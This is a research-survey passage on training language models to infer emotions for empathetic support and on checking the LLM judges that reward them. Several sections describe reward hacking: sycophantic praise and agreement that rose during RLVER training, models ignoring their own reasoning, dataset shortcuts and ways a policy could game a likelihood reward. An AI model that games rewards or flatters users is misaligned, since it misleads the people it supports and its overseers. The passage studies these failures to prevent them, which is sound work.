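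The simulator has one advantage over an ordinary judge because it is given a description of what the character wants. If a birthday scenario specified that the seeker is hurt and hopes someone will notice, a reply that cheerfully accepted "it's fine" would lower the score. The reply in the original example would probably still score well despite the misreading. A developer could compare the policy model's emotion step with the simulator's description of the character, but RLVER doesn't do this.

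People can also feel better without being understood. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the simulated seeker feels blameless and wants the supporter to agree. Agreeing would probably raise the score even if the seeker was to blame. Praise became much more common during training, and Wang and colleagues count this as progress because it improved the seeker's mood.

### Fixed rules and annotated answers

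*CARE* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that a simple program can calculate. Its policy model writes four parts before its reply: the context, the seeker's interpretation of it, the resulting emotion and a support plan. The reward is 1 if the format is right, all four parts appear in order and the plan names the strategy recorded in the data set. Otherwise it is 0.

The birthday reasoning, rewritten in this format, would receive the full reward if the recorded strategy was to ask a question, because the reward does not check "the seeker feels neutral" against the message. A correct reading would receive no reward if it led to a sensible strategy other than the recorded one.

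Reinforcement learning raised the share of plans that matched the recorded strategy from 28.6% to 30.3%. When Zhu and colleagues removed the emotion part from the reasoning, the share was still 30.1%. The model could earn this reward almost as often without inferring an emotion, so the reward does little to train it to infer the right one. Removing all four parts of the reasoning lowered the share to 26.3%, so the structure as a whole did help.

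Three psychology experts preferred CARE's replies to those of three other models in 68% to 91% of comparisons. None of the three was the version of CARE with only supervised training, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward. In the paper's example of a good reply, CARE's reply matches the human reference almost word for word, yet Zhu and colleagues criticize the reference for playing down the seeker's concern and praise CARE for challenging a distorted belief. They also quote a phrase that isn't in CARE's reply as printed, so the figure may contain an error.

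*Psyche-R1* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewards correct answers to psychology questions. Some questions have several correct options, and an incomplete answer earns partial credit if it includes no wrong options. If the correct options are A, C and D, the answer "A, C, D" earns 1, "A, C" earns 0.67 and "A, B" earns −1. A separate reward covers the format. The trained 7-billion-parameter model did about as well on psychology exams as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

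This reward is hard to exploit because it relies on an answer key. But it tests knowledge of psychology, and a model can correctly answer questions about how appraisals lead to emotions and still misread a particular seeker. Dai and colleagues also prepared 73,000 empathetic dialogues but used them only for supervised training, so the reinforcement learning stage never rewarded the model for understanding someone in a conversation.

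A model rewarded only for its answers can also end up not using its reasoning to reach them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle and tested whether it used its reasoning and whether that reasoning was complete enough to follow. For the first test, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and recorded how much the probability of the final answer changed. For the second, they had another model answer from the reasoning alone, then checked whether seeing the question changed its answer.

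The first measure fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. Where both ended up very low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better. Adding both measures to the reward improved them without lowering accuracy, and a little supervised training beforehand also helped. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct, though. When a model sends a cheerful reply because it wrongly thinks the seeker feels neutral, it is still using its reasoning, and a reader can still follow it.

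### Predicting what a person does next

Behaviour gives some evidence about a person's mind that doesn't come from a judge. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained models to infer people's goals from their actions, without any labels for the goals. The policy model reads the actions so far, *a*, and proposes several hypotheses *m<sub>i</sub>* about the person's mental state, each with a probability *q<sub>i</sub>*. Its reward is

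$$R = \sum_i q_i \log\big[P(a \mid m_i)\,P(m_i)\big] - \sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

Here *P*(*a* | *m<sub>i</sub>*) is how likely the actions would be if the hypothesis were true, and *P*(*m<sub>i</sub>*) is the prior, or how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with. The second sum discourages the model from committing to one hypothesis too early.

In a simple grid world, a planning program calculates how likely the actions are. In household tasks, a language model estimates both this likelihood and the prior. The prior is partly a defence against reward hacking. Without it, a policy model could propose that the person wants every item in the house, which would make almost any action seem likely.

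An assistant that used the inferred goals sped up simulated household tasks by 19.1% after training, compared with 2.3% before. Without the second sum in the reward, the speedup was 5.2%. In a test with 12 human participants, the speedup was 19.7% with the trained model and 2.6% with the untrained one.

A developer could extend this method to emotional support by treating the seeker's next message as the action. Suppose the birthday seeker answers, "I just stayed in. I didn't really tell anyone." Suppose also that this message has a probability of 0.04 if the seeker is hurt and 0.01 if they are indifferent, and that the two readings were equally likely beforehand.

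| Probability the model gives to "hurt" | Reward |
|---|---|
| 20% | −4.52 |
| 50% | −3.91 |
| 80% | −3.69 |
| 100% | −3.91 |

The reward is highest at 80%, the correct probability under Bayes' rule. Complete certainty receives no more reward than an even split. This improves on a judge that gives +1 or −1, because it rewards the model for expressing the right amount of doubt.

The main difficulty is that feelings constrain what people say less than goals constrain what they do. If a hurt seeker and an indifferent one are equally likely to write the same message, the best response is to repeat the prior. That prior would probably come from a language model, so training would favour the interpretation to which that model assigns the highest probability. In *ThoughtTrace*, models inferred people's reactions poorly even though their input usually included the next message. The method should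 work better when a seeker corrects the supporter, since "I'm not angry, just tired" is much more likely to come from a tired seeker than an angry one.

There is also no planning program for conversations, so a language model would have to estimate how likely a hurt person is to write a certain sentence. This estimate is again a judgement about feelings, but it is at least tied to something the seeker wrote.

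A policy model could exploit this reward too, with a hypothesis such as "the seeker wants to say that they stayed in", which makes the message likely but doesn't explain the feeling. Developers could make this harder by using recorded conversations and hiding the next message from the policy model until it has committed to its hypotheses. MindZero's experiments cover only goals and beliefs, so they don't show whether the method would work for feelings. That seems worth testing, because the method needs no emotion labels and could use messages from real seekers.

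### Theory-of-mind questions with known answers

Tests of theory of mind also come with answer keys, but a model can sometimes find the answers without reasoning about anyone's mind. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Hi-ToM, a test with stories about people leaving a room while objects are moved. One question asks where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. A simple rule is to answer with the location of the beans when Nathan left, regardless of Emma and Jack. Rules of this kind give the correct answer to 95% of all Hi-ToM questions, and 99% of those with three or four nested beliefs.

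Zhong and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in eight data sets. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules, then tested each rule on questions the model had not been shown. A rule counted as a shortcut if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether surface features, such as the length of an option, revealed the answer. Four of the eight data sets had shortcuts.

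Training on one of these four, ExploreToM, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on that data set from 62.0% to about 95%, but lowered its accuracy on Hi-ToM from 43.6% to about 35%. So the gain on ExploreToM didn't carry over to similar questions. Hi-ToM is itself a flawed test, though, so the drop doesn't measure how much social reasoning the model lost.

The team then trained models on the data sets with no detected shortcuts, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The table shows accuracy on OpenToM. Its attitude questions ask whether a character feels positive, neutral or negative about what someone else did, so they are the closest to the emotion step.

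| Training of the 7B model | All questions | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 36% |
| Supervised | 83.1% | 65% |
| Reinforcement learning without written reasoning | 78.7% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89.1% | 76% |

The results for emotion are less encouraging. On ToMATO, another of the data sets, reinforcement learning with written reasoning beat supervised training by 3.6 points on questions about intentions and 3.3 on desires, but was 1.2 points worse on emotions. The last difference is small and could be noise, but there is no evidence here that this reward improves inferences about emotions, which matter most for empathy.

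Zhong and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning contained useful information. They removed the final answer from it and gave the rest to the untrained model, whose accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. Reasoning often went unused on puzzles, but the puzzles where this happened were ones that a model could learn without it. On OpenToM, training without reasoning did much worse. An answer-only reward probably encourages useful reasoning mainly when the model can't find the answer any other way. Even then, the reasoning can contain errors that the reward misses, as it did in Social-R1.

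### Steps that a rule can check

A program can check each step of a task if the steps are fixed. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) trained a model to assess whether flaws in a medical trial could have biased its results. Medical guidelines divide this assessment into short questions. To assess randomization, for example, the model decides whether the report describes a method, whether that method was random, whether anyone could have predicted the sequence, and whether the groups differed at the start. It picks each answer from a short list, and a program compares the answer with a reference label.

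| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.9% |
| Final answer | 81.5% |
| Final answer, plus steps scored by a general judge | 78.2% |
| Final answer, plus steps scored by a medical reward model | 76.8% |
| Final answer, plus the right sequence of steps | 83.1% |
| Final answer, plus the right steps and labels | 87.9% |
| Right steps and labels, without the final answer | 40.2% |

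Checking only the sequence of steps, much as CARE does, added 1.6 points to the final-answer reward, and checking their content as well added another 4.8. The two rewards that relied on a model to score the steps did worse than the final answer alone, although the paper's text describes them as an improvement. This is a concern for empathy-related reasoning, where developers usually have to rely on such models. The last row is also discouraging, because emotional support has no final answer to combine with the step rewards.

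The check against the reference labels is exact, but a language model generated those labels. Llama 3.1 405B was given the correct final rating first, so some labels could be justifications for that rating. Two master's students found 96.7% of the labels they checked correct, which is reassuring, but they checked only 20 of the 2,946 cases.

Parts of empathy-related reasoning could use rules in the same way.

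| Step | What a rule could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Quoted words appear in the seeker's messages, and names and dates match | An inaccurate paraphrase or an important omission |
| Emotion | The label matches the seeker's own report, or fits the appraisals the model wrote down | A consistent misreading when the seeker has given no report |
| Strategy | The reply carries out the plan, for example by including a question | Whether the plan suits this seeker |

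For the emotion step, the policy model could fill in a short form before naming an emotion, stating whether the event matters to the seeker, whether it helps or harms them, and who is responsible. A rule could then reject clear contradictions, such as joy about an event marked as purely harmful. The rule would have to be lenient because appraisals and emotions are only moderately linked. It would also miss the mistake in the birthday example if the model wrote that the event didn't matter and then concluded that the seeker felt neutral.

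Only information from the seeker can reveal that kind of mistake. The writers in CAREBench reported both their appraisals and their emotions, so a program could compare a policy model's form with the writer's own answers. Developers would need many more such reports than CAREBench's 1,000, preferably from real support conversations, and would have to keep some out of training to test the result.

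## Checks to run before and during training

Developers can find many of a judge's weaknesses before it gives any rewards, provided people have labelled enough reasoning steps. The later checks rely on the earlier ones, so the order matters:

1. Have experts label each reasoning step, and measure how well they agree.
2. Measure the judge's wrong-step recall and false rejection rate for each kind of step, and compare its agreement with chance.
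3. Ask the judge stricter questions and see which verdicts change.
4. Plant errors in good reasoning, including swapped emotions and causes.
5. Repeat the judgements, and change the order of the input.
6. Compare judges from other model families.
7. Find out whether the judge's confidence shows when it should withhold a verdict.
8. During training, have people label fresh outputs and repeat the earlier checks on them.

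### Expert labels for each step

Mistakes in the labels affect every figure calculated from them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 emotion steps are wrong, and the experts mark all 200 as wrong, along with 40 (5%) of the 800 correct steps. A perfect judge would reject only the 200 wrong steps, so its measured recall would be 200/240, or 83%. A judge that scored 80% on these labels would have almost no room to improve.

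For COMPEER, Wang and colleagues recruited 20 trained annotators through a crowdsourcing platform. Two people labelled each step true or false, and a third decided when they disagreed. Fleiss' kappa was a respectable 0.69, but the third vote gives a definite label even to steps that people can reasonably read in two ways. Developers should keep the individual votes and let experts answer "can't tell". Experts should also record whether a wrong step contradicts the message or only goes beyond it, because a judge may catch one kind of error and miss the other.

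When experts disagree a lot, a judge can look better than it is. For *EMPATH* (2026), Chacón Sartori's benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, two psychologists compared conversations from two systems. A model judge agreed with one of them in 76% of comparisons and with the other in 60%, while the psychologists agreed with each other in only 47%. The judge therefore met the common standard of agreeing with each expert at least as well as the experts agree with each other, but this was very easy because the psychologists agreed no more often than they would by chance. Each percentage is also based on only 15 to 21 comparisons.

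If experts often disagree about a kind of step, the developer should improve the labelling guide before testing any judge. A more informative standard is to score the experts the same way as the judge. With three experts, a developer can take the steps on which two agree and calculate the third's recall and false rejection rate.

### Recall and false rejections for each kind of step

The number of labels depends on how precise the figures need to be. For a 95% confidence interval that extends a margin *m* on either side of a recall *r*, the number of wrong steps is approximately

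$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, r(1-r)}{m^2}$$

Estimating a recall of 0.80 to within 0.05 takes about 246 wrong steps. If 23% of steps are wrong, experts have to label about 1,070 steps to find that many. The other 824 steps are correct, which is enough to estimate a false rejection rate of 5% to within 1.5 points. A recall of 0.50 is the hardest to estimate and takes 385 wrong steps, so a developer who can't guess the recall in advance should plan to have about 1,670 steps labeled.

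These totals apply to each kind of step, but 1,070 outputs are enough for all three kinds if errors are about equally common in each. The formula assumes independent steps, so each step should come from a different conversation.

Wang and colleagues' test set is smaller than this, with 563 samples. In it, 25.5% of the steps are wrong, or about 144 of each kind if they are evenly spread. In the revised version of their paper, the best judge, a trained reward model, caught 67% of the wrong situation steps, 43% of the wrong strategy steps and 30% of the wrong emotion steps. With 144 wrong steps, the emotion figure has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the judge is clearly weaker on emotion than on situation. A developer who reported only the average recall, 47%, would miss this difference.

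Experts can find errors faster by labelling more outputs from weak models or difficult conversations. This doesn't distort recall by itself, although the extra errors may be easier or harder for the judge to catch than usual ones. Experts shouldn't select steps by the judge's verdicts, because a sample containing only steps the judge rejected would give any judge a recall of 100%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) also recommends including outputs from several models, since a judge can have biases that affect only some of them.

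### Agreement beyond chance

Exact agreement, the percentage of verdicts that match people's, makes judges look better than they are. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 general judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, where a judge compares two replies, the judges matched people's choices 79% to 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Exact agreement was at least 33 points higher than kappa for every judge, including models released in 2026.

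Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between percentage agreement and kappa, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. They put chance agreement at about one third, and at that level 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, which the percentage leaves out and kappa appears to include. The percentage therefore counts lucky matches and omits some of the hardest cases. A developer who discarded every step on which experts disagreed would also make the mistake of omitting hard cases.

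A judge's result on one benchmark did not reliably predict its result on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness. General benchmarks therefore can't replace testing the judge on reasoning steps from the developer's own data.

Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how common errors are. The table shows a judge that catches 80% of wrong steps and rejects 10% of correct ones, however common errors are.

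| Share of steps that are wrong | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | *r* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 88% | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 89.5% | 0.39 | 0.70 |

The judge is equally good in each row, but its accuracy rises while its kappa falls. Collot and colleagues recommend *r* − *f*, or balanced accuracy, which contains the same information on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, 8.3% of responses broke a rule. One judge caught 76% of these and wrongly flagged 15% of the others, while a second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge scored higher on accuracy and F1, but the first scored higher on *r* − *f*, at 0.61 compared with 0.49. *r* − *f* is also the better measure for a reward judge because it determines how much more reward a correct step receives than a wrong one. Kappa is still useful for comparing experts with one another, because neither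 expert's labels are assumed to be correct.

### Stricter questions

A judge's scores can depend heavily on how the rubric is written. In *EMPATH*, a language model played people seeking help and talked to three chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the 57 conversations twice. The first time, it gave ratings from 1 to 10 based on general descriptions of good and bad behaviour. The second time, it answered five yes-or-no questions for each quality, such as whether the chatbot had asked about the person's safety, and the share of criteria met became a score out of 10.

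The stricter rubric lowered the average score from 8.49 to 7.14. Scores fell by at least a point on 10 of the 19 qualities and rose on five. Clinical appropriateness fell from 7.7 to 4.0. The top-ranked model also changed, from GPT-5.5 under the general rubric to Claude Opus 4.7 under the strict one.

Chacón Sartori concludes that the general rubric had inflated the scores. This is plausible, especially for qualities that require interpretation, but no clinician scored these conversations, so the comparison can't show which rubric was more accurate. Each quality also had only three conversations, and each failed criterion costs two points, so failing one or two more of the 15 criteria lowers a quality's average by about a point.

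A developer with labelled steps can test whether a stricter judge prompt works better. The developer could replace the question of whether the emotion step is correct with three others: whether the message supports the emotion, whether the seeker mentioned the cause, and whether the step adds anything the seeker didn't say. The stricter prompt is better only if it raises recall by more than it raises the false rejection rate.

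### Planted errors and swapped causes

Ordinary outputs may contain too few errors of a given kind to measure how well a judge catches them. Developers can insert such errors deliberately, as PRMB does with flawed counselling replies. A test could start from a correct reasoning step, such as "The seeker is hurt because their best friend forgot their birthday", and change one detail at a time.

| Change | Edited step |
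|---|---|
| Large change of emotion | The seeker is delighted that their best friend forgot their birthday. |
| Smaller change of emotion | The seeker feels neutral about their best friend forgetting their birthday. |
| Different cause | The seeker is hurt because their best friend refused to celebrate with them. |
| Unsupported addition | The seeker is hurt because their best friend forgot their birthday again. |
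| Harmless paraphrase | It hurts the seeker that their closest friend didn't remember the day. |

A judge should reject the first four and accept the last, provided experts agree with each edit.

The test should include small errors as well as large ones. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), people rated the empathy of replies to the same question. Some pairs contrasted an empathetic reply with a short neutral one, and others contained two replies of similar length and content that differed only subtly. GPT-4o agreed with people about which reply was more empathetic in 78% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%, but both were less reliable on the subtle pairs. An older measure based on warm language agreed in only 31%. GPT-4o also wrote most of the replies, so its result may not carry over to other models' text.

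Each planted error should appear in both plain and warm wording, to show whether warmth makes the judge more lenient. If the judge catches 60% of 200 planted errors, the margin of error is about 7 points, so a large difference between the two wordings would be easy to see.

### Repeated runs and changed order

A judge should give the same verdict when it sees the same step again, but this is a weak test because a judge that accepts everything is also perfectly consistent. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for consistency across repeated runs, yet it chose the reply in its favoured position about 69% of the time instead of 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and chose its favoured position about 62% of the time.

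Consistency can also fall on harder material. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the two replies, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 8% of MT-Bench items and 25% of JudgeBench items. This matters directly for a reward that compares a policy model's reply with a reference. A developer can test a judge of single steps, which doesn't compare two replies, by changing the order of the answer options or asking whether the step is wrong instead of correct.

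The policy model's outputs also vary between runs. Chacón Sartori repeated whole conversations five times, and Claude Opus 4.7's score for providing crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10. GPT-5.5 had scored 6 for detecting a crisis in the original test but averaged 9.4 over the repeats. These differences reflect changes in the conversation as well as any inconsistency in the judge's scoring. To separate the two, a developer should sample several outputs for each message and have the judge score each output more than once.

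### Judges from other model families

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can validate judges of emotional conversations without a human standard. They note that people often disagree about such conversations and that human evaluations are rarely reproducible. They rely instead on three kinds of evidence: judges from different model families agree, a finding holds with judges other than the main one, and the scores reproduce a known ordering of models by capability.

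Their results support using different judges. When the same judge scored a conversation twice, the noise was 0.095, compared with 1.439 between judges, so rerunning one judge doesn't address most of the variation. The choice of judge also affected the size of one of their main findings. GPT-5 often gave advice when it should have listened, and an instruction to listen raised its score for restraint by 3.46 points according to the main judge. Two judges from other families also found an improvement, but of only 1.67 and 1.50 points.

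Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. Suppose 200 of 1,000 steps are wrong, and two judges reject the same 60 wrong steps and accept everything else. They agree perfectly, but each catches only 30% of the wrong steps. Similar training data or a shared preference for fluent text could produce such shared errors. Judges that reproduce a known ranking of models could still be favoring fluency, because more capable models usually write more fluently too.

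Huang and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. On real support conversations, their four judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.85, but with participants' own ratings at only about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. Two of their three kinds of evidence also use the same group of judges, and they say their method doesn't replace a pilot study in which people use the same rubric. A separate test is more convincing because it resembles planting errors. They created synthetic models with known behaviour, and the scores confirmed 13 of 16 predictions about how the models should rank.

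*EMPATH* has a similar limit. Two judges from different companies gave scores within one point of each other 93% of the time, agreement that Chacón Sartori describes as "reliability, not validity". Close agreement was also easy because most scores were between 8 and 10.

If a developer uses several judges for the reward, the rule for combining them matters. The table shows three judges that each catch 30% of wrong steps, reject 5% of correct ones and make independent errors.

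| Rule | Recall | False rejection rate | *r* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 30% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Reject if at least two judges reject | 22% | 1% | 0.21 |
| Reject if any judge rejects | 66% | 14% | 0.51 |

A majority vote makes lenient judges even more lenient. Rejecting a step whenever any judge objects works much better here, but only because the judges miss different errors. If all three made the same mistakes, every rule would give the same result as one judge. The labelled steps can show how much the judges' mistakes overlap. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats this overlap as a part of a judge's reliability separate from its accuracy.

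### Confidence and abstention

A judge could abstain on steps that are too uncertain for a verdict. This works best if the judge's confidence is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right.

A model's stated confidence can be badly calibrated. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna answered legal multiple-choice questions, some of which had no correct option. When no option was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Having it abstain below 90% confidence greatly reduced the wrong choices, but finding such a threshold requires labelled data. The probabilities a model assigns to possible verdicts might be a better guide, but Norman and colleagues couldn't test whether these were calibrated because most providers don't reveal them.

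Researchers have developed several ways of setting the threshold from labels:

- Collot and colleagues (2025) recommend the threshold with the highest *r* − *f*, tested on a separate set of labels.
- *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses a threshold that keeps the error rate among the judge's verdicts below a chosen limit with high probability. An uncertain judge first searches the web and abstains if it is still uncertain, though a search can't reveal what a seeker feels.
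- *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) learns a confidence estimate from data. This met a target of 85% agreement with people more reliably than assuming that GPT-4's confidence was perfectly calibrated.
- Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that higher confidence may not mean lower risk when a judge compares many replies. Their method first narrows the replies to a shortlist, then selects one or abstains.

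When wrong steps are rare, a reward judge that accepts everything can still meet a limit on the overall error rate. Developers should also measure recall and false rejections among the verdicts the judge gives, and check how often it abstains on wrong steps.

Developers also have to decide what reward to give when the judge abstains. In GRPO, a reward of 0 can penalize an abstention as much as a rejection, even though 0 is halfway between +1 and −1. If the judge accepts three outputs and abstains on the fourth, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if the judge had rejected it. Leaving that output out of the comparison avoids the penalty, but the policy model might then learn to write vague steps that make the judge abstain, so developers should watch whether abstentions become more common during training.

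### Fresh labels as the policy model changes

A judge that does well on all these checks can still fail later, because training changes the policy model's outputs. Experts should therefore label new random samples at intervals, without seeing the judge's verdicts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the judge's recall of wrong steps from 80% to 60%, they need about 80 wrong steps from before the change and 80 from after it. Finding 80 takes about 350 labels if 23% of steps are wrong, but 1,600 if training has reduced the share to 5%.

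*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on the model it judges. When Mistral Large assessed two small models' answers to biology questions, its *r* − *f* was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. A policy model's outputs may also change enough during training to affect a judge's accuracy.

Developers can use *r* and *f* to estimate the true error rate from the judge's verdicts. If a share *w* of the steps is wrong, the judge rejects a share *q* = *rw* + *f*(1 − *w*). Solving for *w* gives

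$$w = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which comes from medical testing. If *r* = 0.36, *f* = 0.05 and the judge rejects 10% of steps, the true error rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.36 − 0.05), or about 16%. In 1,000 steps, the judge would reject 58 of the 161 wrong ones and 42 of the 839 correct ones, for a total of 100.

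The estimate is still uncertain. If the developer estimated *r* and *f* from the 1,070 labels described earlier and then had the judge assess 10,000 new steps, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a confidence interval of about 11% to 22%. Having experts label 1,070 of the new steps would narrow it to about 14% to 18%. With a judge this weak, the correction is useful mainly because it lets a developer reuse old labels.

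Reusing labels is safe only if *r* and *f* stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that the correction then remains valid even if errors become more or less common. Fiedler tested cases where the two rates differ between models. In biology, Gemma was about 5 points more accurate than Qwen, but the correction with shared labels estimated that Gemma was 33 points less accurate, with a confidence interval that excluded any lead for Gemma.

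The correction also fails when *r* is close to *f*, because it divides by their difference, which is then close to zero. Suppose a judge has GPT-4o's recall of 4.3% on emotion steps and rejects 4% of correct ones. The estimated error rate is 33% if it rejects 41 of 1,000 steps, 67% if it rejects 42, and 100% if it rejects 43. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a judge that does better than random guessing, but a judge that does only slightly better still gives useless estimates.

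A good estimate of the average doesn't fix the individual rewards. In the example with 100 rejections, the developer learns that about 42 were mistakes, but not which ones. Applying the correction to every reward wouldn't help either, because it would shift and scale them all in the same way, and GRPO's normalization would cancel the change.

Fiedler found another method more reliable. It starts from the error rate in a fresh human-labelled sample, then adjusts it according to the difference between the judge's rejection rates on all outputs and on the sample. The weaker the judge, the smaller the adjustment, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. Even this method put Gemma's lead in biology at 13 to 15 points instead of 5.

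Developers should compare the reward with the human error rate at each interval. If the reward keeps rising while the error rate doesn't fall, they should pause training and repeat the planted-error tests using the policy model's current style. They should also rephrase some of its new outputs, because Tiwari and colleagues' experiment suggests that a judge's sensitivity to wording may not show before training.

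### No accepted pass mark

There is no accepted score at which a judge is good enough to give rewards. Collot and colleagues note that researchers don't agree on how to evaluate judges. Norman and colleagues propose a limit of 0.10 for position bias in highly consistent judges, but they chose this number themselves. Fiedler describes *r* − *f* and its stability between models as "warning signals rather than acceptance criteria".

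A fixed pass mark would be hard to justify, because the same judge becomes less useful as errors become rarer. The table shows a judge with 80% recall and a 5% false rejection rate.

| Share of steps that are wrong | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|
| 23% | 83% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 2% | 25% |

When 5% of steps are wrong, the false rejection rate has to be below about 4.2% for most rejections to be correct. A developer can use this calculation to set a limit on false rejections based on the error rate expected late in training, rather than the rate at the start.

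At a minimum, the whole confidence interval for *r* − *f* should be above zero for each kind of step, in both plain and warm wording. The judge's results should also be close to those of an individual expert scored in the same way. If the judge meets these conditions for situation and strategy but not for emotion, the developer can leave the emotion score out of the reward until a better judge is available.
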